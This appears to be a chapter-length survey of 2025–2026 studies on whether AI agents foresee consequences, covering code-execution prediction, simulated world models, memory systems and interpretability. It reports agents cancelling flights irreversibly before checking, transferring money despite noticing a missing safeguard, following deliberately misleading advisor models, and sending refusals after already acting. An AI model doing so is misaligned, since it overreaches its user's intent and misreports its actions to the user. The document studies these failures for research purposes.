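In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave larger models a harder test of whether they can follow a changing state. Each model received a program's source code and input and had to predict what the program would do. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run the code. The test has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contest problems.

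One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates three counters at each character. The models had to give its final output for one string of five characters and another of 1,002. For the longer string, they also had to give the counters' values after 501 characters and after the loop had finished.

| Model | Final output, shorter run | Final output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
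|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
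| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all four kinds of question, GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with reasoning and 25.2% with almost none. So even strong models need to write out their steps, at least on problems this hard.

Longer runs were harder. In 2,397 comparisons between a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program, 528 answers went from right to wrong on the longer run and 147 went from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues warn that the longer inputs also changed which parts of the code ran and how large the numbers were, so length may not be the only cause.

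The questions about intermediate values were even harder. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes find the final output without following the program. For example, the string of 1,002 characters repeats "01", so a formula would give the total. A model might also recognise a contest problem and know what the program is for. Neither shortcut gives the counters' values halfway through as easily. But these questions also used slightly altered code and a stricter answer format, which may have lowered scores.

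Most of these programs are self-contained, but one is a routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library. The best setting got 6 of 120 questions about it right, and the other six settings got none right. That is only one routine, but Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, found that models had similar difficulties with twelve real Python projects. They ran the projects' tests, recorded what happened, and turned the recordings into 480 questions. One question is which of ten tests of a simulation finish normally and which stop with an error.

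The best of five models answered 37.7% of the questions correctly. It did comparatively well on local questions, such as which branch a function takes, but got only about 6% right on dataflow questions, which require tracing where each value was set and where it was later used. The researchers read 299 of this model's wrong answers and judged 93% to be real misunderstandings rather than formatting slips or small numerical errors. The model left out paths that the program took, added steps that never ran, and generalised from a few tests to all of them.

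An agent needs to understand dataflow before it deletes a column, because the deletion can break whatever still reads from that column. The test questions require exact lists and values, but an agent often needs only a rough prediction, such as that the old phone numbers will be gone. The result therefore doesn't mean that an agent would miss such a danger more than nine times out of ten.

Taherkhani and colleagues give several reasons why a coding agent needs to predict what code will do, even though it can usually run the code to find out. Some software won't run because a service or configuration file is missing, and some is unsafe to run. A test run also shows only what happened with the inputs the agent chose, so the agent has to decide which inputs are worth trying and predict what the program would do with others.

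### Training a model to predict

Developers can train a model directly to predict the effects of actions. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. Language models normally learn code as text. The Meta team also ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. During training, the model saw a function's code and had to predict each line that would run and the variables that would result. It also learned from 3 million trajectories of agents fixing bugs, in which it had to predict both the agent's commands and the computer's responses.

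The finished model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval, a test of predicting the output of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long. In one example from the Meta team, the model writes a program, makes up test inputs, predicts the outputs, and compares its predictions with the real results. The team hadn't directly trained it to do this. The team says its evidence that such abilities help agents is preliminary.

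Results from a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the model are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues report that adding the recorded Python runs to the training raised its score on CRUXEval, which tests how well a model predicts what code does, from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the share of bugs it fixed on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. The model may not have used its new ability when fixing bugs, or the ability may not have mattered, because an agent on SWE-bench can run the code and read the result. Prediction would be more valuable in a test where some actions were irreversible.

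The recorded Python runs also left out global variables and effects outside the program, such as deleted files or changed databases. The agent trajectories would have covered some of these, but only when they appeared in a command's output.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict exactly what a terminal screen will show, given the session's history and an agent's next keystrokes. The developers use it as a simulator in which other agents can practise. Such a model could also let an agent preview a risky command, if the agent asks for the preview and takes it into account.

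### An exact copy to try things in

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving each agent a copy of its environment in which it could try an action before taking it for real. The copy started in the same state and followed the same rules, so its predictions were always right. This largely rules out an inability to predict, leaving the other two failures as possible explanations.

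The agents were models that can interpret images. In four visual tasks, they had to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, find their way through a building, control a robot arm, and push boxes in Sokoban. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the copy | Success without the copy | Success with the copy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
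| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Five of the nine models used the copy in fewer than a third of their tasks, even though its answers were always correct. The Llama models used it most and did worse with it than without it. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and by very little. GPT-5 improved mainly on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, and on Sokoban, where it rose from 6% to 14%. In both games, one wrong move can be fatal. GPT-5 did slightly worse at finding its way through the building.

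Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the cases in which the copy helped or hurt. When it helped, it mostly improved the agent's plan or its understanding of the state. When it hurt, agents often got stuck in loops or kept changing their plans without making progress, and some misread the simulated result or lost sight of the goal. Agents also tended to try only the action they already favoured, so they didn't see whether another would be better, and they sometimes dismissed the copy's results. Forcing every agent to try its actions in the copy first lowered average success on all four tasks.

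The evidence for poor judgement is weak because agents may have had good reason to avoid trying actions in the copy of the environment. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each trial uses up one of the agent's limited number of turns. An agent that tried every action in the copy before taking it would run out of turns sooner, and forcing it to do so would make this worse. Qian and colleagues also found that agents did worse the more they used the copy, but harder tasks could explain both the heavier use and the worse results.

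Some of the errors may come from misreading images. A model that misjudges a picture of the lake will also misjudge a picture of what the lake will look like next. A database agent, by contrast, would get its preview as text, such as a list of the rows a command will delete. The study didn't include Claude or Gemini, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. The low usage rates are therefore fair evidence that these models often didn't try to look ahead, but weaker evidence about current coding agents.

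### Acting first and declining afterwards

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on pairs of text-based tasks using simulated office tools, for jobs such as booking travel, sending money and managing files. In one version of each task, the agent should do what the user asks. The other version changes a single detail so that doing it would be a mistake, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair fully right.

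On average, the agents passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should not. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both versions right in 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would look for a seat before cancelling, since the cancellation can't be undone. Some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

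Liu and colleagues use the term post-hoc abstention for cases where an agent carries out the critical action and then writes a final message declining the task. It happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back. On tasks that would change something, two OpenAI models did it much more often, GPT-5.1 in 10.1% of such runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. The final message can be misleading, because a user who reads a refusal will assume that nothing has happened. Some of these messages may still be true, such as a report that a rebooking failed, but they come after the agent has already acted.

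In another 19.7% of the runs, agents went ahead without objecting. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. Some of these agents may have seen the evidence without predicting the harm, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for checking a payment was missing and then transferred $500 anyway.

The flight cancellations look more like a failure to try. The agents could have searched for seats at any time, and eventually did, but they started with the step the user had mentioned first. Another result fits this explanation. When agents should have held back, they refused about equally often whether the task would change something (63.0%) or only produce a report (62.0%). An agent that considered the consequences would presumably be more careful with a bank transfer than with a summary.

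Language models wrote both the tasks and the simulated systems, although three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each approved at least 94% of them. Each model attempted each task only once, so the rates for individual models are rough. Simulated transfers also can't show how often agents do comparable damage in real systems.

### Rating advice as harmful and following it

An experimenter can also ask an agent what it expects an action to do. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* while another model advised the agent. The agent had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best of four online listings without falling for a scam, or pick the one of four code changes that fixed a security hole. The advisor, GPT-5, knew the right answer and, depending on its instructions, gave good advice or tried to mislead the agent.

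Without advice, the six models succeeded in 67% to 74% of the tasks. Good advice raised the average success rate by about 20 percentage points, and harmful advice lowered it by about 41. The effect varied a lot. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites but only 10 on the code changes.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (ideal). The average was −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for good advice, and every model rated good advice higher. So the models could generally tell which actions were bad, but they often took them anyway.

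Robinson and colleagues attribute this to misplaced trust in the advisor. The result fits the third failure, in which the agent predicts the harm and ignores it, but it fits the second at least as well. The agents rated the advice because they were asked to, and may not have considered its quality otherwise. The models may also have followed harmful advice mainly when they wrongly rated it as good, which an average would not show.

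Telling the agents that advice might be manipulative, and that they should follow it only if they believed it was right, raised success under harmful advice by 18 points, but by less than one point on the code changes. The larger gain suggests that part of the problem was that agents weren't trying to judge the advice.

The researchers also built a harness that makes the decision by formula. One copy of the model chooses an action without seeing the advice. Another copy works out which action the advisor wants, and a third rates that action without reading the advisor's arguments. The harness keeps a score *λ* for how much to trust the advisor, which starts at 0.5, and a fixed score *τ* for how often the model succeeds on its own. A rating *v* changes the trust score by

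*λ*(new) = *λ* + 0.5 · |*v*| · (*P* − *λ*),

where *P* is the probability that the advisor is helpful, given the rating. The harness then takes the advised action if *λ* is greater than *τ*, and the model's own choice otherwise.

With this harness, success under harmful advice rose by 36 points, which recovers most of the loss. For the first decision, *P* is (1 + *v*)/2, so a typical harmful rating of −0.47 lowers *λ* to about 0.44, while a typical good rating of 0.54 raises it only to about 0.57. Both are too low if *τ* is 0.7, roughly the models' average success without advice, because the harness then follows the advice only if the rating is above about 0.89. In tasks with a single decision, such as choosing a listing or a code change, the harness therefore mostly ignored the advisor. The models seem to have done better because they made their choice without reading the bad advice, rather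 than because the harness made them use their own predictions. With a helpful advisor, the harness lowered success by 17 points, removing most of the benefit of good advice.

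## What changes when agents have or lack memory of past work

Agents can use notes and records from their own earlier sessions. These can contain facts that an agent has no other way of knowing, which help it foresee consequences. But an agent can also copy an old action from them, whether or not that action suits the present case.

### What coding agents keep between sessions

Coding agents can now keep some information between sessions. Anthropic's documentation describes ways to bring earlier text into a new Claude Code session, and several other coding agents keep notes. The earlier text can come from three places.

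| Stored text | Who writes it | How it reaches a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Project instructions, such as "always run the full tests" | Usually the user | The harness adds the file to every request |
| Notes on what an agent has learned | The agent | The harness or the agent reads them |
| The history of an earlier session | The harness | The user reopens the session, or an agent searches the records |

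*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes Nerveplane, an open-source add-on that gives Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode a shared memory. It keeps a database on the user's machine, with a ledger of project decisions and a store of facts that agents can search by keyword.

All of these methods add text to the prompt without updating the model's weights. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent memory, describes this as adapting by reusing experience, without retraining. An agent that reads "the backup tool wrote an empty file last month" will probably check the next backup. If someone deletes the note, the agent returns to its earlier behavior.

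Memory therefore helps only if someone records the right fact, the software finds it at the right moment, and the model acts on it. The search often fails. In *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent searched the records of 300 earlier bug fixes for one related to its current task. It chose the record the benchmark labels as related in only 22% of tasks, or 35% when it searched short summaries instead. Other records may also have been useful, so these figures may somewhat understate how well it searched.

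Stored text can also mislead agents. Ding and colleagues note that an old summary can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired. Outdated notes similarly misled small models about locked files within a single session. A summary can also leave out the exact name or date needed for a later action. The survey finds that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving memories than on correcting or removing them.

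### A decision that the code doesn't record

Muku tested what an agent loses when it has no memory of a past decision. A small repository contained two login modules that offered the same function, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. One session recorded the team's decision. A new session then had to choose which module to import.

Muku ran Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 five times each without memory and five times each with it. Both models chose the wrong module every time without memory and the right one every time with it.

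The agents' replies suggest that they reasoned correctly about the code. Without memory, they called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed. Better reasoning couldn't have helped them. Suppose the team was equally likely to approve either module. The code and the request look the same in both cases, so an agent without memory picks module A with some probability *p*, whichever module the team approved. It is right with probability *p* if the team approved A and 1 − *p* if the team approved B. Its average chance of being right is

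½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

A stronger model might have a different *p*, but its average would still be one half.

The same calculation shows that the drop from 100% to 0% exaggerates the benefit of memory. An agent that guesses should be wrong about half the time, so ten random guesses would all be wrong only about once in a thousand experiments. Both models probably chose the unapproved module for some shared reason, such as its name or its position in the folder. If the team had approved that module instead, both models might have been right without memory.

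With no mistakes in only five runs, the true mistake rate could still be as high as 43%, by the statistical method Muku uses elsewhere in the paper. Muku had already withdrawn one result from a similar test because the scoring program had marked correct replies as wrong. In that result, memory seemed to raise a strong model's adherence to past decisions from 70% to 100%. The new test checks which module the agent's code imports.

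In another of Muku's tests, the missing fact was a change another agent was making at the same time. One agent changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another agent, working on a separate copy of the code, had to write a function to add up invoices. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote working code in none of 15 runs without a warning, and in none with a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. It succeeded in all 15 when the instructions spelled out the change and the order in which to combine the work.

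Haiku succeeded in only three of five runs with the same full instructions, so an agent can fail even when it has the missing fact. In the failed runs, Haiku made a stray edit or left the change incomplete. The results with vague warnings suggest that a note has to include what changed, but Muku's full instructions came earlier as well as being more detailed, so the timing may also have mattered.

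### Reminding an agent of something it can look up again

Losing a fact matters less if the agent can find it again. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) studied this within single tasks, using a small open model, Gemma 4 31B. The harness compacts the conversation once the prompt reaches 14,336 tokens, so the agent may lose what it learned earlier. In Renor's version, a helper agent explores the repository, and the harness puts the helper's latest finding back into the prompt after each compaction.

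Renor set the rules before running the experiment, but the final main comparison differs from the original plan, and the paper documents the change.

| Tasks | Solved with the reminder | Solved without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | +8.3 points (−2.1 to +18.3) |
| Another 50 | 18 | 23 | −10.0 points (−20.2 to +0.7) |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 point (−8.3 to +6.3) |

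The reminder seemed to help on the first 48 tasks and to hurt on the next 50, and overall it made almost no difference. Chance could easily explain both results. When Renor ran the agent twice on the same 48 tasks without the reminder, the outcome changed on nine of them, or 19%. The full experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit or harm.

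The most likely reason the reminder had no effect is that the lost findings were about files the agent could still read. In 16 earlier runs without the reminder, 53 of the 83 exact repeats of a command, file read or question came after a compaction, so the agent often looked things up again. But the reminder didn't measurably reduce the number of repeats either, so it may not have contained what the agent needed.

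The reminder was also a rather weak form of memory. It carried only the latest finding, and the harness had something to insert at only 71 of 122 compactions. It also made every request about 2,000 tokens longer, which filled the context window sooner. Renor had asked the agent to write its own notes, but the agent did so in only 6 of 48 runs. Renor also develops a commercial memory product, which gives Renor no obvious reason to prefer a null result. Unpublished internal data from that product show that agents ask for stored memories on about one prompt in 24 unless the software supplies them automatically.

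### Copying the nearest past case

A memory of past work can be useful and still encourage an agent to copy. Researchers know which past cases an agent received from a memory store and can change them, but they have to infer which fixes were in a model's training data.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested directly whether agents copy past work. They gave three agents a store of past tasks, each with the output an agent had produced. For every new task, the software added the most similar past tasks and their outputs to the prompt as examples. The researchers then measured the similarity between the old and new tasks, and between their outputs.

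| Agent | What it does | Similarity of tasks | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Writes code to answer questions about hospital records | How close the questions' embeddings are (lists of numbers that represent meaning) | A plagiarism score for the two programs |
| AgentDriver | Predicts a safe path for a car | Distance between numerical descriptions of the driving situations | Distance between the paths |
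| CIC-IoT Agent | Identifies types of attack from network traffic | Average difference between the traffic measurements | How close the answers' embeddings are |

For the driving agent, the similarity of two paths *v*₁ and *v*₂ is

exp(−‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²).

This is 1 for identical paths, 0.37 when the squared distance between them is 1, and 0.02 when it is 4.

All three agents produced more similar outputs when the tasks were more similar, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. They found the same relationship when they ran the driving agent on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model they used for most of their results.

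By itself, this is weak evidence of copying. Similar tasks usually have similar correct answers, so an agent that worked out every answer afresh would show the same relationship. The paper also presents the relationship mainly in graphs of running averages, without a correlation coefficient, and two running averages can rise together because the memory store grows. According to the appendix, the driving measure compares the agent's path with the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying. This may be a mistake, because the main text compares new outputs with retrieved ones.

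The effect of wrong examples is better evidence, because an agent that works out its own answers should be able to reject some wrong ones. The researchers compared four rules for what to store in memory.

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
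| Add only tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Compared with adding nothing to memory, storing everything lowered the driving agent's success rate by eight points, while storing only outputs that passed a strict check raised it by ten. The strict check stands in for a human reviewer who always knows the answer, so a real system would probably do less well. On network attacks, the choice of what to store made little difference.

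Xiong and colleagues also replaced the driving agent's stored paths with the correct ones while keeping the retrieved cases the same. Its performance immediately improved, so its original mistakes must have come partly from the recorded answers it was following. With the two looser rules, the performance gap widened during the run. A bad path led to another bad path, which the software stored and later retrieved as an example. In a separate test, adding random errors to the initial examples made performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing to its memory.

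This is good evidence of copying, but only for this kind of agent. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and the prompt presented old cases as examples, which encourages a model to follow them. A language model also has little to reason about when it predicts a path from a list of numbers.

Removing old cases from memory could also help. Some looked similar to the new task but repeatedly led to poor results. When the software deleted these and rarely used cases, the hospital agent's accuracy rose from 39% to 43%, while its memory shrank from 1,012 cases to 248.

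### Past bug fixes and stronger agents

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on a task that requires more reasoning, fixing bugs in real repositories. The software, REM, turns the record of an earlier fix into a document of about 270 tokens that explains where the bug was, what caused it, and how the earlier agent fixed it and checked the fix. A new agent reads the closest matching document before it starts. If its first attempt fails a test, REM also shows it the edits from the earlier fix for one turn, then removes them.

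With Claude Sonnet 4.5, REM raised the share of bugs fixed from 24.9% to 27.6%, averaged over three rounds of 99 tasks. In the 297 paired runs, the agent succeeded only with REM in 20 and only without it in 12. Chance could produce a difference that large (*p* = 0.22). The 17% drop in cost per task was a clearer effect.

When the researchers gave Sonnet a summary of an unrelated fix, it mentioned only 3% of the file, function and class names in the summary, compared with 69% of those in REM's documents, so it wasn't copying whatever it was given. It solved 23 tasks, the same number as without memory in that round. A fix for a similar bug with a different cause would be a harder test, because an unrelated fix is easy to dismiss.

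Giving the agent the complete record of the right earlier run didn't help much either. The agent solved 24 tasks, and the cost rose by 70%. So agents seem to use a short explanation better than a long list of past actions.

Chen and colleagues then tried the system on four more models, with one run per condition. The table shows how many of the 99 tasks each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Retrieved document only | Full REM | Document from the related fix |
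|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

The retrieved document helped the three weaker models slightly, but the two strongest did worse with every form of memory. Their scores fell even when they were given the document from the fix that the benchmark labels as related, so poor retrieval can't fully explain the drop. Chen and colleagues think an agent that would have found the bug by itself relies on the old fix instead of its own reasoning.

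If so, memory can lead an agent to copy past work instead of working things out. But the evidence is thin. If 19% of outcomes change between identical runs, as in Renor's experiment, the total for 99 tasks will typically shift by about four. The weaker models gained no more than that. Opus 4.8 lost eight tasks, about twice as many, but all its scores with memory are compared with the same single run without memory. If that run was lucky, every form of memory would look harmful. Chen and colleagues measured document use only for Sonnet 4.5, so it isn't known whether Opus 4.8 copied the old fixes or was distracted by them.

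### When lessons lead to more bad lessons

Many memory systems store lessons, such as rules or summaries, because full records are long. Writing a lesson requires guessing why a run succeeded or failed, and the guess may be wrong.

Suppose a backup fails because the shop's disk is full, and the agent writes, "Backups don't work on this server, so skip them." The next agent changes the schema without a backup, and by luck nothing goes wrong. From that successful run, the software draws a new lesson, "Schema changes don't need a backup," which remains even if someone deletes the first lesson.

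In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. They tested three open models in simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agents added to their memories from practice tasks, then attempted separate test tasks. The table averages the final results over the nine combinations of model and environment. The figure for the agent without memory is the simple average of the paper's results.

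| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each new task | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates its results. On average, agents did better with every kind of memory than with none, but they did worse with both records and stored lessons than with records alone. There were exceptions to the average benefit of memory. In the science experiments, Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 20.0% of tasks with records alone, 9.4% without memory and 7.2% with both records and lessons.

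The best system, by Wang and colleagues, retrieves old records and decides whether to use them directly or write guidance from them. The guidance might describe actions to imitate, a general strategy or mistakes to avoid. The agent uses it once, then the software discards it. To test whether discarding it mattered, the researchers compared this system with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks.

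| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing guidance hurt performance in all four cases. It hurt Llama, the weaker model, most, whereas in the REM experiment the strongest models lost most. This may be because REM's documents described bugs that earlier agents had solved, while the agents in this experiment learned from their own attempts. A weak agent makes more mistakes to draw bad lessons from, and may be less able to recognise that those lessons are bad.

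The experiment doesn't show that reproducing errors caused the losses. Stored guidance may simply have taken up space or suited only the task the agent wrote it for. Wang and colleagues found that lessons associated with failure tended to precede other such lessons, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish a cause.

### Checking a lesson before following it

An agent can't easily tell whether a lesson from a past run is sound if it sees only the lesson. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to an explanation of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that run. The agent reads all the lessons at the start. Its instructions tell it to open the record when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run.

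An average score can hide the harm that memory does, because new successes cancel out new failures. Lee and colleagues therefore measured two rates separately:

Gain = the share of tasks failed without memory that the agent solves with memory

Regression = the share of tasks solved without memory that the agent fails with memory

The main experiments used DeepSeek-v4-Flash on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, crafting in a version of Minecraft, and customer service.

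| System | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% when run again |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

When the researchers reran the agent without memory (the first row), it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved, so a failure that appears after adding memory may not be caused by the memory. Even with the lessons alone, the agent had fewer such failures than in the plain rerun. With three older memory systems, the rate of these failures was about as high as in the rerun or higher.

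To identify failures that memory caused, Lee and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory but failed with one of five memory systems. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each of the 355 failures with a successful run to find where they diverged. It traced 52% of the failures to something in memory that the agent had followed.

| Cause, according to the model | Failures |
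|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was valid but didn't apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

In one household task, the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. According to a stored rule, the task ended once the object was beside the lit lamp. The rule contradicted the record it was based on, but the agent followed it and failed a task it could solve without memory. This is very close to copying without foresight, since the agent didn't check whether the task had ended. But the categories are based on another model's reading of the agent's reasoning, which may not reveal why the agent acted as it did.

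WikiTrace cut the number of failures caused by wrong or inapplicable lessons to 13, compared with 26 when agents had only lessons. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and used it. With the same lessons but no records, the agent followed the wrong lesson. Agents can therefore reject bad advice from past work when they have the evidence and a reason to look at it.

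In the simulated environments, agents using WikiTrace opened a past record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. WikiTrace's advantage over lessons alone was 10.4 points when the agent opened a record after running into a problem or doubting a lesson, and 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. Waiting for a problem before checking suits a game in which the agent can try again, but an agent about to delete a database column would have to check before anything went wrong.

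The records may not explain all of the improvement. Even in runs where the agent never opened a record, WikiTrace did better than lessons alone, by 0.6 to 12.4 points. The instruction to question lessons may have made the agent more selective, and the agent reported using fewer of them.

### What an agent can't foresee without memory

The two login modules show that a gap in memory can excuse an agent for missing a consequence. An agent can't foresee a consequence that depends on a fact missing from both the model's general knowledge and everything the agent can inspect. In the shop, only some of the facts that matter are missing from both.

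| Fact | Where an agent without memory could find it |
|---|---|
| The script will delete the old column | In the script |
| The new version needs the new table | In the new version's code |
| The backup tool has produced an empty file | In the backup, if the agent opens it |
| Customers have placed orders since the backup | In the times of the latest orders |
| An accounting program on another server still reads the old column | Perhaps in the database's logs, otherwise from a person or a note |
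| The owner promised an auditor last month to keep the old column | Only from a person or a note |

If an agent misses one of the first four facts, it either didn't look or didn't work out what the fact meant. Memory could still help it know where to look.

By contrast, an agent could not discover the promise to the auditor by reasoning about the code, however strong its model. Memory would help only if someone had recorded the promise, and even then the record could be out of date if the audit had since finished.

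Even so, an agent that doesn't know about the promise can know that promises of this kind exist. It can tell from the script that the deletion is permanent, and from general knowledge that other people and programs may depend on a column. That is enough reason to ask the owner or keep the old column for a while, which takes little effort. The models in Muku's test recognised that the code didn't give them enough information to choose, and then guessed. Lack of memory therefore doesn't explain why an agent deletes the column without asking.

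## Evidence from inside the models

Commands and written reasoning often don't show whether an agent foresaw a consequence, so some researchers examine the calculations inside the model. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use. If a model plans ahead, some sign of the plan should appear in its activations before it appears in the text.

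### Reading activations and changing them

Probing means training a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from the activations. In the shop, a researcher could record an agent's activations over many runs, label each run by whether a current backup exists, and find weights **w** such that

probability of a backup = σ(**w** · **h**),

where **h** is the list of activations and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new runs, the activations contain information about the backup.

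The agent may still ignore that information and change the schema either way. To find out, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activations and watching what the agent does. One method, called steering, adds the average difference between the two kinds of run:

**h**′ = **h** + α(**μ**(no backup) − **μ**(backup)),

where each **μ** is an average and α sets the strength. Another method, patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the agent now makes a second backup, although its prompt says that one exists, and a random change of the same size has no such effect. The agent must then be using those activations to choose.

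Probes for future events are especially easy to misread. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's later outputs, but counting doesn't require a plan. They say a model plans a word only if a representation of that word in its activations causes the model both to write the word later and to write earlier words that prepare for it.

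### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or Texas. They traced which features activated others to form a hypothesis about how the model reached an answer, then tested it by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original model.

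In one case, researchers asked a model for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The "rabbit" features had also raised the probability of the word "like", so the planned ending influenced the words before it.

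The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This is good evidence that the model can use a chosen word to shape a line. But the 70% measures how often an inserted plan worked, not how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method could have missed some.

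### Two steps of geography and a sum

The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. They found features for Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Similar swaps worked for other places, though the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when the new place wasn't a US state. They present these swaps as individual examples, without a success rate to compare with the 70% for poems.

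The model also used a shortcut from the question to Austin alongside the two-step route. So a single answer can involve both matching and working something out.

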